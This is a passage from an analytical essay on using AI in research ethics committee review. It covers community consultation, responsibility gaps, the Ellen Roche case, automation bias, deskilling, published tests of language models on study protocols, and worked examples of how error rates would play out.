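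Interviewers share some of these concerns. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), 17 of them tried follow-up questions written by AI, which a human colleague could edit or hold back. They worried that the wording might be harmful, and that missed non-verbal cues and divided attention would make interviewees feel less respected. *MimiTalk* (2025) found human interviews better at capturing emotional nuance and cultural context.

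Some participants may still tell a machine what they would hide from a person. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one person found certain topics hard to talk about because of past trauma, and two others thought a machine might be easier to talk to because it would not judge them. A resident who fears that shelter staff will hear about his drinking might be more honest with software, if he trusts that his answers will stay private. A trial could therefore offer participants both a person and a machine to talk to.

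Researchers can also plan for distress in advance. *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* tested an AI counselling agent with students. Any sign of severe distress or imminent risk ended the session, and the student immediately received referral information. This rule does not require the software to feel anything, but it only works if the person's answers reveal the danger. A referral may also be less useful to a shelter resident without a phone than to a student with a campus clinic. The resident may be left alone with numbers he can't call, so the plan would need to include someone in the building who could help him.

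### Why committees have lay members

Ethics committees include non-scientists and people from outside the institution partly for what they know. A former shelter resident can tell the other members which promises residents will not believe. AI could supply some of this knowledge if it had learned from enough accounts of life in shelters.

Lay members can also have standing to speak for a community, which knowledge alone doesn't give. If a former shelter resident tells the committee that people in shelters would find the payment plan insulting, current residents can disagree with her or ask for someone else to speak for them. A model's prediction of their views, even an accurate one, gives them no part in the decision. In the US, committees that oversee genetic engineering research must include at least two members from the local community. Hosseini and colleagues argue that nobody can replace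 these members in representing the community and speaking up for its environment.

Lay members are often weak representatives. Nobody elects them, and a retired teacher on a hospital's committee may know no more about shelters than the doctors do. Such a committee could recruit a former shelter resident or ask many residents for their views. Asking many residents takes a lot of work, which AI might reduce.

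### What 102 community interviews showed

In some emergency research, nobody has time to ask for consent. US rules allow such studies under an exception from informed consent, but researchers must first consult the community. The PediDOSE trial needed this exception to test a simpler way for paramedics to choose a drug dose for children having seizures. Its researchers held 10 to 14 interviews at each of 20 centres, using a guide with 46 questions.

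Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing patient perspectives with large language models*, later tested whether AI could analyse the transcripts. PECARN, the research network behind the work, reports a total of 102 interviews from nine sites in its summary *Can AI Help Us Better Understand Community Perspectives in Clinical Trials?* GPT-4 scored 3,692 answers on a scale from very negative to very positive, and three human reviewers scored a sample of 123.

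GPT-4 agreed with the reviewers' average score less closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.69) than the reviewers agreed with one another (0.78 to 0.92). GPT-4 also gave extreme scores more often. In 4.7% of scores, it rated an answer positive when the human reviewer rated it negative, or the reverse. If that rate held for all the answers, GPT-4 would have reversed the ratings of about 170.

PECARN reports that the AI matched human reviewers more than 95% of the time on whether an answer showed support or concern. That figure appears to count any score as a match unless it was the opposite of the human one, so "neutral" and "very negative" would match. A committee reading only the summary could miss many mild objections.

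GPT-4 did better at sorting answers by theme. Reviewers agreed with GPT-4 on an answer's category 86.8% of the time, and with one another 86.7% of the time. For scoring, agreement varied by model. Of the three models the team ran on its own computers, two had kappas of only 0.31 and 0.44, while the third reached 0.63. All the models date from 2023, and newer ones may well agree more closely with people.

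Even if AI agreed more closely with the human reviewers, other problems would remain. The reviewers were all investigators, so the study measured whether AI interprets a community's answers as researchers do, not whether either interprets them as the community meant them. Without data on who gave each answer, Kornblith and colleagues could not check whether GPT-4 misread some groups more than others. Even correct scores can mislead. One question with mostly negative scores asked whether people wanted to know anything else, and a common answer was "nothing else".

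People had already conducted the interviews, and the ethics board had received the transcripts, so the analysis tested only whether AI could sort what a community had said. That is a much smaller job than consulting the community. Kornblith and colleagues recommend this sorting as a supplement to human reading. Their method links each category to the answers it is based on, so a committee member can go back and read them.

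She would sometimes need to. Suppose the shelter team interviewed 60 residents, and 59 were happy to have the trial's visits at the nearby clinic. The other resident said people avoid the clinic because its security guard throws them out. A chart would show 98% support, but the committee should probably move the visits.

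## Who answers for a decision, and whether human sign-off is enough

If someone dies in a study that should never have gone ahead, the family can ask who approved it and why. Some philosophers think that delegating such decisions to AI could leave nobody who can fairly be asked to answer for them. The usual remedy is to have a person sign off on the AI's recommendation, but this only helps if that person has judged the study for themselves.

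### How responsibility can go missing

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the premise that people can be held responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. Ordinary machines rarely make responsibility hard to assign. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, and so is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

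Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The argument goes:

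1. People can fairly answer for a harm only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine often cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Such machines will therefore cause some harms for which nobody can fairly answer.

Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by stopping its model from learning once it is in use. But nobody can read a neural network's weights as a list of rules, so the developers still couldn't foresee the model's verdict on a particular protocol.

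One could object that people often answer for risks they know only as statistics. A hospital that installs a model after learning that it misses 3 dangerous protocols in 100 has chosen to accept that risk. Matthias doesn't think statistics settle who is responsible for a particular error. Sparrow considers a similar objection in *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow rules out three candidates for blame:

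- The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Blaming them for its choices would also be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer resembles a gunner, who accepts that some shells will land off target. But the comparison weakens as the weapon chooses more of its own targets.
- The aircraft itself cannot answer, because punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

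Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because soldiers owe it to their enemies that someone at least accepts responsibility for killing them. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why the person was killed. Research participants surely have at least as strong a claim to know who is responsible for decisions about them and the reasons for those decisions.

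Suppose an AI system had the power of decision over the shelter trial and approved a suicide plan that relied on phoning participants. A man without a phone then kills himself. Matthias's two conditions would apply to the people involved roughly like this:

| Who | Did they know the plan was faulty? | Could they have prevented the approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | No, the developer never saw the protocol | Only by building or testing the model differently |
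| The hospital that installed the model | No | Yes, by leaving the decision to its committee |
| Committee members | No, they never read the protocol | No, the hospital had taken the decision away from them |
| The research team | They should have, since they wrote the plan and knew the shelter | Yes, by writing a better one |

The last row shows an important difference from the aircraft. A research team always carries out the study after it is approved, so the man's family still has someone to ask if the committee's work is delegated. But they lose the independent person who was supposed to check the team's plan.

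### Is there really a gap?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that such a gap exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), which describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a person, that person can answer for it and there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, there is still no gap, because there is no culprit to find and it was a mistake to demand one.

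The first half of the dilemma is convincing for most research, but the second half is less satisfying. Perhaps nobody deserves blame when a rover falls into a hole on Mars, but an ethics committee exists so that someone considers the risks to participants beforehand. If a hospital arranges things so that nobody does, the family's complaint is reasonable even if no individual is to blame for the verdict.

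Tigard also suggests practical remedies: taking action afterwards against designers, programmers or users, or changing how people deal with the technology in future (quoted in Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025, *Mele’s Digital Zygote*). Søgaard and Stamatiou doubt that anyone could do the first fairly, since developers cannot tell in advance which of a network's errors are foreseeable. But they don't think this creates a special gap for AI, because they believe people are no better at telling which consequences of their own actions are foreseeable. *Find the Gap* similarly points out that people routinely have gaps in knowledge and control, yet still hold one another responsible.

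Others think too many people are responsible, rather than too few. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener distinguishes being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive on, and the parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they fulfilled that duty.

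By this standard, the hospital, the research team and probably the developer would all owe the dead man's family an answer. The family would have difficulty getting one, since each could say the others were responsible. Committees already have this problem without AI. If a board approves a study by eight votes to two, none of the eight made the decision alone, and each may have relied on the member who knew most about the drug.

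One way to deal with this is to decide beforehand who will answer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A university could similarly name a vice-president to answer for its AI reviewer. The family would then have someone to ask, and the vice-president would have a strong motive to test the system. But she might know no more about the shelter trial than the developer did.

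### The death of Ellen Roche

A real failure shows what answering for a decision can involve. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old lab technician, inhaled a drug called hexamethonium as a volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University and died about a month later. Hosseini and colleagues, who use the case to warn about AI in ethics review, give the year as 1998, but it was 2001. Bren (2001), writing in the FDA's magazine that autumn, dates her death to June 2, and federal officials visited the university that July.

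The Office for Human Research Protections (2001), which oversees federally funded research on people, reported in a letter of July 19 that the investigators and the ethics committee had both missed published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage. Routine database searches and recent textbooks would have revealed it. The FDA had never approved the drug for inhalation, and the supply the researchers bought was labeled for laboratory use only. The committee did not know about the label, and it had approved a consent form that called hexamethonium a "medication" and did not mention possible lung damage.

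Roche was the third participant to inhale the drug. The first had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The investigators did not promptly report this warning, and they gave the drug to others before the symptoms had gone.

The researchers and the committee had each relied on the other. Hopkins officials said the committee had trusted the information from an investigator it knew to be experienced. The investigator's lawyer said his client had counted on the committee to tell him whether he needed the FDA's permission.

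The university then investigated itself and concluded that the study had most likely caused Roche's death and that the committee should not have approved the consent form. According to Bren, the university took full responsibility. The federal office suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, which California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* put at 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants. Three days later, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) lifted the suspension on conditions. Riskier studies had to wait until a committee had properly discussed and approved them at a meeting, and the university had to send monthly progress reports. The university also planned to add another committee and train its members.

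An institution could do nearly all of this if an AI system had approved the study. It could apologise, stop its research and replace the system. Finding out what went wrong would be different. Federal officials did this by interviewing 21 committee members, reading the files of more than 60 protocols and listening to recordings of two meetings. Hosseini and colleagues argue that nobody can explain an AI system's wrong answer by examining its calculations. But an investigator could give the same model the hexamethonium protocol again, add the missing studies on lung damage, and see whether the verdict changed. People's reasons can also be hard to recover. The medical school had no minutes for 18 of the last 21 committee meetings.

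Hosseini and colleagues fear that AI could make such deaths more likely, for example if its summary of a drug's safety record left out a risk. That could happen, but the Roche case is not evidence for it, because people made all the errors. A program that simply prompted for safety data on the inhaled drug might have helped, because the committee received too little and did not request more.

### Signing off without judging

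The federal officials found a problem at Hopkins that went well beyond one study. Small subcommittees looked at protocols before the full committees met. The university said this was triage, to have all the important issues ready for the meeting. But the full committees did not hear presentations of most protocols or discuss them individually. The Office for Human Research Protections objected to the university's use of subcommittees to pre-empt the full committee's review, though not to subcommittees as such.

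The university's written policies had not shown how little the full committees discussed. Officials discovered this only after three days of reading records, interviewing people and listening to recordings. If a hospital replaced the subcommittee with an AI system that recommended a decision, its full committee could easily discuss just as little, and the hospital's policy would still say that people decide.

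Hosseini and colleagues argue that having a human in the loop is not enough. People must also be in charge, so that others can hold them accountable. They cite papers that journals published with AI-generated errors and later retracted. Authors, editors, reviewers and copyeditors were all in the loop, and none of them stopped publication. A person is especially unlikely to catch mistakes without training or an incentive to look for them.

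These retractions show that human checks can fail, but not how often, because errors that editors catch before publication don't lead to retractions. Hosseini and colleagues say little about how to tell whether someone is in charge, but Matthias's conditions suggest a test. A member who signs off on the shelter trial needs to know what is in the protocol, including that many participants have no phone. She also needs enough time and authority to reject the AI's recommendation. A member with 40 approvals to sign before lunch can formally reject any of them, but she doesn't know enough about each protocol to meet this test.

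Matthias argued that if an expert could check everything a machine did, there would be no need for the machine. This is too strong for ethics review, where a second reader may notice things the first one missed, but it does apply to time savings. Committee members who still read every protocol in full will save little time by using AI, and their approval means less if they stop reading.

### Automation bias

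Even a member who has time to disagree may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To take an invented example of how much this could matter, suppose 40 protocols each contain a serious flaw. A careful member working alone would catch 80% of the flaws and miss eight, while a model would catch 90% and miss four.

- If the member reads everything as carefully as before, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, both will miss a flaw in about 40 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8 protocols.
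- If she carefully rereads only a quarter of the protocols that the model wrongly clears, she will catch 4 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8 of its four misses, and about three flaws will get through.
- If she accepts every clean report, four flaws will get through, just as they would without her.

Four is still better than eight, so a hospital that cared only about the number of flaws might prefer the model with an inattentive member to the careful member alone. But the hospital could not honestly tell participants that a person had judged the risks, because the model would have made the decision, whatever the policy said.

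Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested whether people follow a machine's moral advice. They gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, and advice from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice. ChatGPT had argued on both sides when asked more than once. Participants' judgments moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They underestimated the influence of the advice, and 80% said they would have given the same answer without it.

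The experiment differs considerably from ethics review. Its participants were members of the public who judged an artificial dilemma alone, with little at stake, while committee members read long documents and argue with one another. But training may not protect people much from the influence of AI advice. *Robots in the moral loop* found that such advice could also shift the moral judgments of military cadets, whose education included ethical decision-making. That study used only one type of trade-off and did not test the effect of repeated advice, which a committee would receive.

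For a committee, the most worrying result is that people didn't notice the effect, so it couldn't rely on its members to report that the model had swayed them. Labelling a report as AI-generated would not solve this, and Krügel and colleagues conclude that transparency is not sufficient. The advice may also change without the members' knowledge. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that a later version of ChatGPT gave more utilitarian advice on two dilemmas, putting more weight on the total good than on individual rights. If an update had the same effect on a committee's model, members might gradually accept more risk to participants for the sake of useful results, and think they had changed their own minds.

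### Deskilling

People may also get worse at work they leave to a machine, an effect called deskilling. Hosseini and colleagues expect it in ethics review but offer no measurements. The best-known recent figures come from a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced it, and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards.

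The doctors may have come to depend on the software to direct their attention. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences between the patients or the doctors' workloads could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from judging whether $400 would put pressure on a homeless man. The closest equivalent in ethics review is noticing a danger that nobody has pointed out, such as a suicide-prevention plan that depends on phones. Members who are used to receiving a list of concerns might stop looking for others.

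A committee would need a baseline to detect this. Members do not always start out highly skilled. At Hopkins, for example, the Office for Human Research Protections was concerned that the chairs and members seemed to lack a detailed understanding of the regulations. An AI system that explained each rule as it came up might teach such a committee something, but it might also remove the need for anyone to learn.

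### Asking people first

Both problems depend partly on when members see the AI's opinion. This is another reason to follow Hosseini and colleagues' suggestion and consult the AI only after people have finished their review. The AI could then also check whether the verdict is consistent with other decisions. For the shelter trial, each member would read the protocol and write down a provisional verdict with reasons. The members would then read the model's report, discuss the trial and vote.

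The largest relevant experiment used AI in this order, though on a different kind of review. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) is an interview with James Zou, a computer scientist who helped run a randomised trial on roughly 20,000 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Reviewers wrote their own reviews, and a language model then commented on some of them, for example where a criticism was too vague. Reviewers could ignore the comments, and about 27% of those who received them revised their reviews. Zou says the feedback improved the reviews and made reviewers more engaged.

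This is encouraging because the AI seems to have made people do more work. However, a clearer review can still recommend the wrong decision, and a bad decision about a conference paper rarely injures anyone. The model also commented only on the reviews and gave no verdict on the papers. Zou finds AI strongest on things that someone can check, such as a number in a table that doesn't match the text. It is weaker on subjective judgments, where it can come close to sycophancy. A committee might therefore get more from asking the model "What have we missed?" than from asking whether it agrees.

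Having members judge before they read the AI's report has drawbacks. It saves no reading time, and members who have committed themselves in writing may defend a mistake instead of accepting a good correction. But it records what they thought without the report, which nobody can know if the report comes first. If members changed their verdicts after reading it, an auditor could check whether the new verdicts were better.

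AI could still do simple screening first, since reporting a missing page doesn't suggest what reviewers should think of the study. Hosseini and colleagues warn that even using AI for triage could influence reviewers, so a committee would have to keep ethical assessments out of this early check. They suggest that a person should decide whether a study qualifies for expedited review. AI could then check that everything needed to support that decision is present.

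### Planted flaws and written reasons

A committee could also test whether its members are paying attention. Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. Similarly, the committee's office could occasionally slip in an invented protocol with a serious flaw, accompanied by an AI report that fails to mention it. If members usually catch such flaws without an AI report but miss them when the report mentions no problems, they are relying on it too much. Repeating the test every year without AI would show whether their own skills were declining.

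A single committee would learn slowly from this. If its members caught 12 of 20 planted flaws, their success rate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 78%. Twenty fake protocols would also take a lot of volunteers' time. A national body could spread the same tests over many committees, though members would have to agree beforehand. The tests work only for flaws that everyone recognises once someone points them out. They couldn't cover opt-out consent, for example, because committees disagree about the right answer.

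Written reasons can cover these disputed questions. US committees must already explain a refusal to the researcher, but a member who agrees with a favourable AI report may only have to vote. A committee could require the members who approve a study to name its most serious risk, say why that risk is acceptable, and cite the part of the protocol that convinced them. In the shelter trial, a member explaining why the suicide-risk plan was adequate would have to look up how staff would reach participants, and might then notice the problem with the phones.

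This has a precedent at Hopkins. Before riskier studies could resume, the minutes had to document a substantive individual review of each study and a vote to approve it. A family could read minutes like these and would know whom to question.

However, members could easily fake their reasons by copying them from the AI's report or asking another model to write them. A chair could make this harder by asking members to explain their reasons aloud, or by collecting the reasons before the AI's report arrives. Members would also need enough time to work out their reasons properly. The Office for Human Research Protections thought that many of the failings at Hopkins might come from committees having too much research to oversee, and recommended more committees and more staff. A hospital that used AI to give each member twice as many protocols would recreate those conditions.

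## What tests on study proposals have found

Nobody has a good figure for how often AI systems miss something dangerous in a study proposal, which is the first thing a hospital would ask before giving its committee such a system. Researchers have published a handful of tests on study proposals, most with ten cases or fewer, and the models identified in them date from 2023 to early 2025.

The tests also set different tasks. They cover extraction, in which a model finds and summarises what the file says, and spotting, in which it points out ethical issues, including ones the research team has not noticed. None of them scored a model's verdict on whether the study may go ahead.

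### Finding facts in the file

In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (2025), Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues tested how well two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could extract information from study documents in Japanese. They used a fictional protocol and consent form that Japan's health ministry had published for training reviewers. The trial would give the cancer drug trastuzumab to patients with advanced tumours and no standard treatment left. The models had to extract its aims and background, its design, and its risks and benefits for participants. Each model did each task ten times, and one researcher compared the answers with the documents. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the document completely.

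GPT-4o got the aims and background right in eight runs out of ten, and GPT-4 in three. Their other answers were partly right. Both models got the design, risks and benefits right every time. One error was shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". BS stands for biosimilar, a close copy of the original drug, so someone reading only the summary could be wrong about which product patients would receive.

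The instructions told the models which numbered sections to read, which makes their perfect score on risks and benefits less impressive. With these detailed instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants every time. When the researchers told it only that it was a reviewer and asked for the benefits, it listed between three and eight. The extra ones included compensation for health risks and protection of personal information, which a research team owes its participants. A committee that counted them as benefits would overestimate what the trial offered.

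*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a test closer to a committee office's routine work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot used 32 standard questions to check the participant information sheets from six trial applications against the standards of the UK's Health Research Authority. Two blinded reviewers marked the answers. The paper reports that Claude was the most accurate and detected more departures from the guidance. Published standards are a good basis for marking this kind of work, but an information sheet can meet all of them and still describe a bad study.

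Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used OpenAI's and Google's models to look for common errors in protocols for animal research. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the models' average precision (the share of flagged errors that were real) was 80% or higher, so as many as one flag in five was a false alarm. Precision doesn't measure how many errors the models missed. The models had difficulty with tables, including the ones that classify the animals' pain and distress. Human experts still reviewed every protocol afterwards, partly to look for more complex ethical issues.

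### Questions about placebos and risks

*Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2024) reports a test of whether language models can spot ethical issues. The researchers gave four models seven validated case studies and asked about the choice of participants, vulnerability, consent information, risks and benefits, and the use of a placebo. These questions were strong hints, since each named an area where there might be a problem.

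The models answered all the questions, and their answers were mostly similar. But some of their first answers were weak on whether a placebo was suitable, the risks to participants, and how to reduce them. Further prompts improved the answers on all three points. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan recommend breaking a complex task into smaller steps and combining several very specific prompts.

In the shelter trial, a weak answer might say that participants should know they could receive a placebo, but not mention that effective antidepressants exist. A committee member could then ask what treatment they would go without and what might happen to them in 12 weeks. But a member who asks those questions has already seen the problem, so the extra prompts would be more useful if the committee's software ran the same set on every protocol, including those that raised no concerns.

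The models also drafted consent documents for the seven cases. All the drafts contained the fundamental elements, but the researchers found jargon, understated benefits and missing risks. A draft like that could pass a checklist of required elements. The consent form in the Johns Hopkins asthma study also failed to mention a risk, possible lung damage.

In a second study, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard ten scenarios about a committee's work. The American Dental Association's *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* reports that the standard was good clinical practice, a set of guidelines for running trials. The platforms identified violations of these guidelines, conflicts of interest, vulnerable participants and gaps in committees' procedures.

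Hosseini and colleagues are more critical, noting that the study did not evaluate the quality of the assessments. The platforms' risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and their suggestions for monitoring research sites were poor. None of the three platforms consistently handled the quorum, the attendance a committee needs for a valid vote. Checking a quorum only requires counting, so a committee shouldn't assume that a model will be reliable on every task that people find easy.

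*Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* (Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi, 2025) tested an even older system, an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. It could not process a full protocol, so the researchers described invented studies in 100 words or fewer. Two research ethics experts discussed the answers and compared them with published work, but did not score them. ChatGPT raised suitable points about consent from people with dementia and the side effects of cancer drugs, but offered no specific measures for psychological concerns.

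Many of ChatGPT's points were generic. One invented study would take blood from dementia patients and test their cognition. ChatGPT advised telling participants about any placebo, although the study involved no treatment. Another would give depressed patients a brain scan and a test lasting one to two hours. ChatGPT warned about the scanner's magnetic field but didn't mention the length of the test. Several paragraphs were almost identical in the two answers. Both answers would score well on a test that only checked whether a model mentioned consent, privacy and risk.

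### Two ethicists and ten AI reports

In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Walsh and Mustafaraj used a real proposal from a group that one of them led. The group wanted to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products, and study how the language in them had changed. Two ethicists reviewed the proposal independently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times, with nearly the same instructions as the ethicists. Walsh and Mustafaraj then sorted the issues raised in all 12 reviews.

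| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o reports (of 5) | Claude reports (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the data | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerable participants | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasons for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Unfair selection of participants | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Whether the methods fit the question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
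| Harm to the researchers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether this is human subjects research | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two ethicists raised 12 different issues between them but agreed on only three, all of which appeared in every AI report. A model that reproduced one ethicist's report exactly would have missed much of what the other found. The researchers did not treat either ethicist's report as the correct answer because they believe there is "no fully objective or quantitative standard" for a good ethics review.

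The instructions listed seven common categories of issue, including consent, privacy and vulnerable populations, and told reviewers not to limit themselves to these. All ten AI reports covered those three. Only the ethicists raised two other issues, neither of which was on the list. One was whether a study of public videos involves human subjects, which can determine whether an ethics committee has any authority over it. The university's board had approved the study as exempt. Hey and colleagues suggest that these issues might have appeared with more runs, or that the models might need explicit prompting to find them.

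Scientific validity was also on the list. It matters ethically because a study that can't answer its research question exposes people to risk or intrusion needlessly. The models' reports consistently mentioned bias in the data, but only two of the ten addressed whether the methods could answer the research question.

All the AI reports raised between six and nine issues, and both models averaged 7.6. Hey and colleagues think these counts depend more on how long the models' answers tend to be than on the proposal. A good review of a sound protocol might raise no issues. If a model finds about eight in every protocol, a committee can't use the number to decide which protocols to worry about. The test used only one proposal, so it can't show whether these models would do that.

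Reports from the same model used quite different words but covered similar topics. Any two shared between 28% and 40% of their distinct words, while their cosine similarity, weighted toward important words, ranged from 0.74 to 0.83. But only one Claude report in five mentioned harm to the researchers, who might find the videos upsetting. A committee could run a model several times and combine the reports, but this would also accumulate false alarms.

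### Rating risk in Oman

A small pilot study came closer to testing a verdict by asking for risk assessments of whole trials (Azeez, AlKindy and colleagues, 2026, *University Medical City Annual Research Day Oman, Convention and Exhibition Centre*). Four committee members assessed five trial protocols using their professional judgment and a structured risk assessment tool. Four AI systems assessed the same protocols using a predefined list of risk variables.

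| Method | Agreement between raters (kappa) | Minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Members' professional judgment | 0.35 | 5.0 |
| AI systems | 0.61 | 9.0 |
| Members with the structured tool | 0.70 | 12.1 |

The AI systems agreed with one another more than committee members did using their own judgment, but less than members did using the structured tool. Since the tool and the AI systems both used a fixed set of questions, much of the gain in consistency may come from the questions. A committee could get that gain without AI by using the tool, which adds about seven minutes per trial. The AI systems also wrote out reasons and suggested ways to reduce the risks, which members might find useful.

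The study's AI assessments matched those from the structured tool 80% of the time. This measures consistency rather than validity, because the study had no answer key and both could have been wrong where they agreed. Five protocols are also too few to estimate kappa precisely.

### Custom tools and newer models

In a survey of 42 custom tools, Kwon and colleagues found that only five could describe a committee's work. They tested the tools' general knowledge rather than their reading of protocols. Some custom tools are presented as able to help with reviews, but Hosseini and colleagues knew of no published report on whether they are valid or reliable for that purpose.

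No one appears to have published a test of 2026 models on study protocols. Researchers have given some newer models medical dilemmas instead. Chandak and colleagues reran their test of clinical priorities with GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* covers 60 dilemmas given to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models. But a reviewer has to find the moral conflict in a long document, while a dilemma already states it.

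Newer models have probably overcome some of the failures in the older tests. GPT-4o, released about a year after GPT-4, scored 80% at extracting the aims, compared with 30% for GPT-4. Length is also much less of a problem than it was for Mori and colleagues. Because newer models reason in steps, they may need fewer extra prompts about placebos and risks. It is harder to guess whether they still keep to the standard headings or find fault with every protocol.

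### Missed flaws among 1,000 protocols

An invented example shows how error rates would affect a committee's work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 protocols have a serious flaw, and an AI system catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 140 protocols, 45 flawed and 95 sound, and miss five flawed ones. A committee working alone that caught 80% of the flawed protocols would miss ten.

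If the AI and the committee both read every proposal, and the committee acts on every correct flag from the AI, the number of flaws that get through depends on how much their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, the committee misses 20% of the five flaws that the AI missed, so one gets through. If the committee misses all five, all five get through.

| Arrangement | Serious flaws missed |
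|---|---|
| Committee alone reads everything | 10 |
| AI alone reads everything | 5 |
| Both read everything and err independently | 1 |
| Both read everything and their errors coincide | 5 |
| Committee reads only what the AI flags | up to 14 |

The AI and the committee would probably make some of the same errors, because they read the same file. If the shelter protocol didn't mention that many residents have no phone, both could accept a plan for responding to suicide risk that relied on calling them. A member who used to manage a shelter might know about the phones and catch a flaw that the AI could not. But if members read less carefully when the AI found nothing wrong, this automation bias would lead them to miss more flaws.

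The last arrangement saves the most time because the committee reads only 140 protocols, but it never sees the five flaws that the AI missed. If it also misses 20% of the 45 that the AI flagged, another nine are missed, for a total of 14, which is more than the committee would miss working alone. A clear explanation with each flag might help members recognise more of the 45, but they would still miss the other five.

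Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, a precision of 32%. Members who kept finding that two flags in three were wrong might start to ignore them. Precision depends on how common the flaws are. If 500 of the 1,000 protocols were flawed, the same system would flag 450 of those and 50 sound ones, and its precision would be 90%. The Pittsburgh figure of 80% for common errors therefore can't show how reliable a flag would be for a rare and serious danger.

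### Why there is no agreed answer key

Researchers can check the information an AI system extracts from a document against the document. To test its answers on ethical issues, they have to choose a standard, and each available standard has problems.

Past committee decisions are an imperfect standard for testing AI systems because committees disagree, as the 12 in Gale and colleagues' study did over opt-out consent. Experts disagree too, as the two ethicists did in their reports on the "Sephora kids" proposal. Japan's health ministry published expert reviews with its fictional protocols, but Fukataki and colleagues could not treat the reviews as the right answers because nobody had published evidence that they were correct.

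Researchers can also write proposals with deliberate flaws, as Grohmann did for EthicAlly. They then know at least some of the right answers, but the test covers only the problems they thought of. If a model raises a different issue, someone has to decide whether it is a false alarm or a real but unintended flaw.

Participants' outcomes are an unreliable standard, though they may seem more objective. If a committee refuses a study, nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone, and flawed studies can end without harm. Suppose a poor plan for handling suicide risk exposes each of the shelter trial's 200 participants to an extra 1 in 500 risk of serious harm. The chance that the flaw harms nobody is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. If the team recruited in shelters only for convenience, that unfairness might never cause an injury.

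Confidentiality makes it harder to build an answer key from real protocols. Fukataki and colleagues consider it inappropriate to put confidential protocols into cloud services such as ChatGPT, and this concern is one reason so few tests exist. Published cases avoid this problem, but they may be in a model's training data, perhaps with the recommended answers.

Researchers could still score models against a partial answer key, using points on which reviewers can usually agree, such as a consent form that lacks a contact for injuries or a protocol that gives a dangerous dose. They could report disputed questions separately. On opt-out consent, for example, they could check whether the model recognises that committees disagree and gives the main reasons on each side.

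### What a decisive trial would measure

Faster reviews and satisfied committee members would not be enough to show that AI helps. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* makes a similar criticism of a pilot by Makridis and colleagues, which gave reviewers extra questions for assessing studies of AI. The pilot reported how easy reviewers found the assessment, but did not show whether the questions changed decisions or protected participants better.

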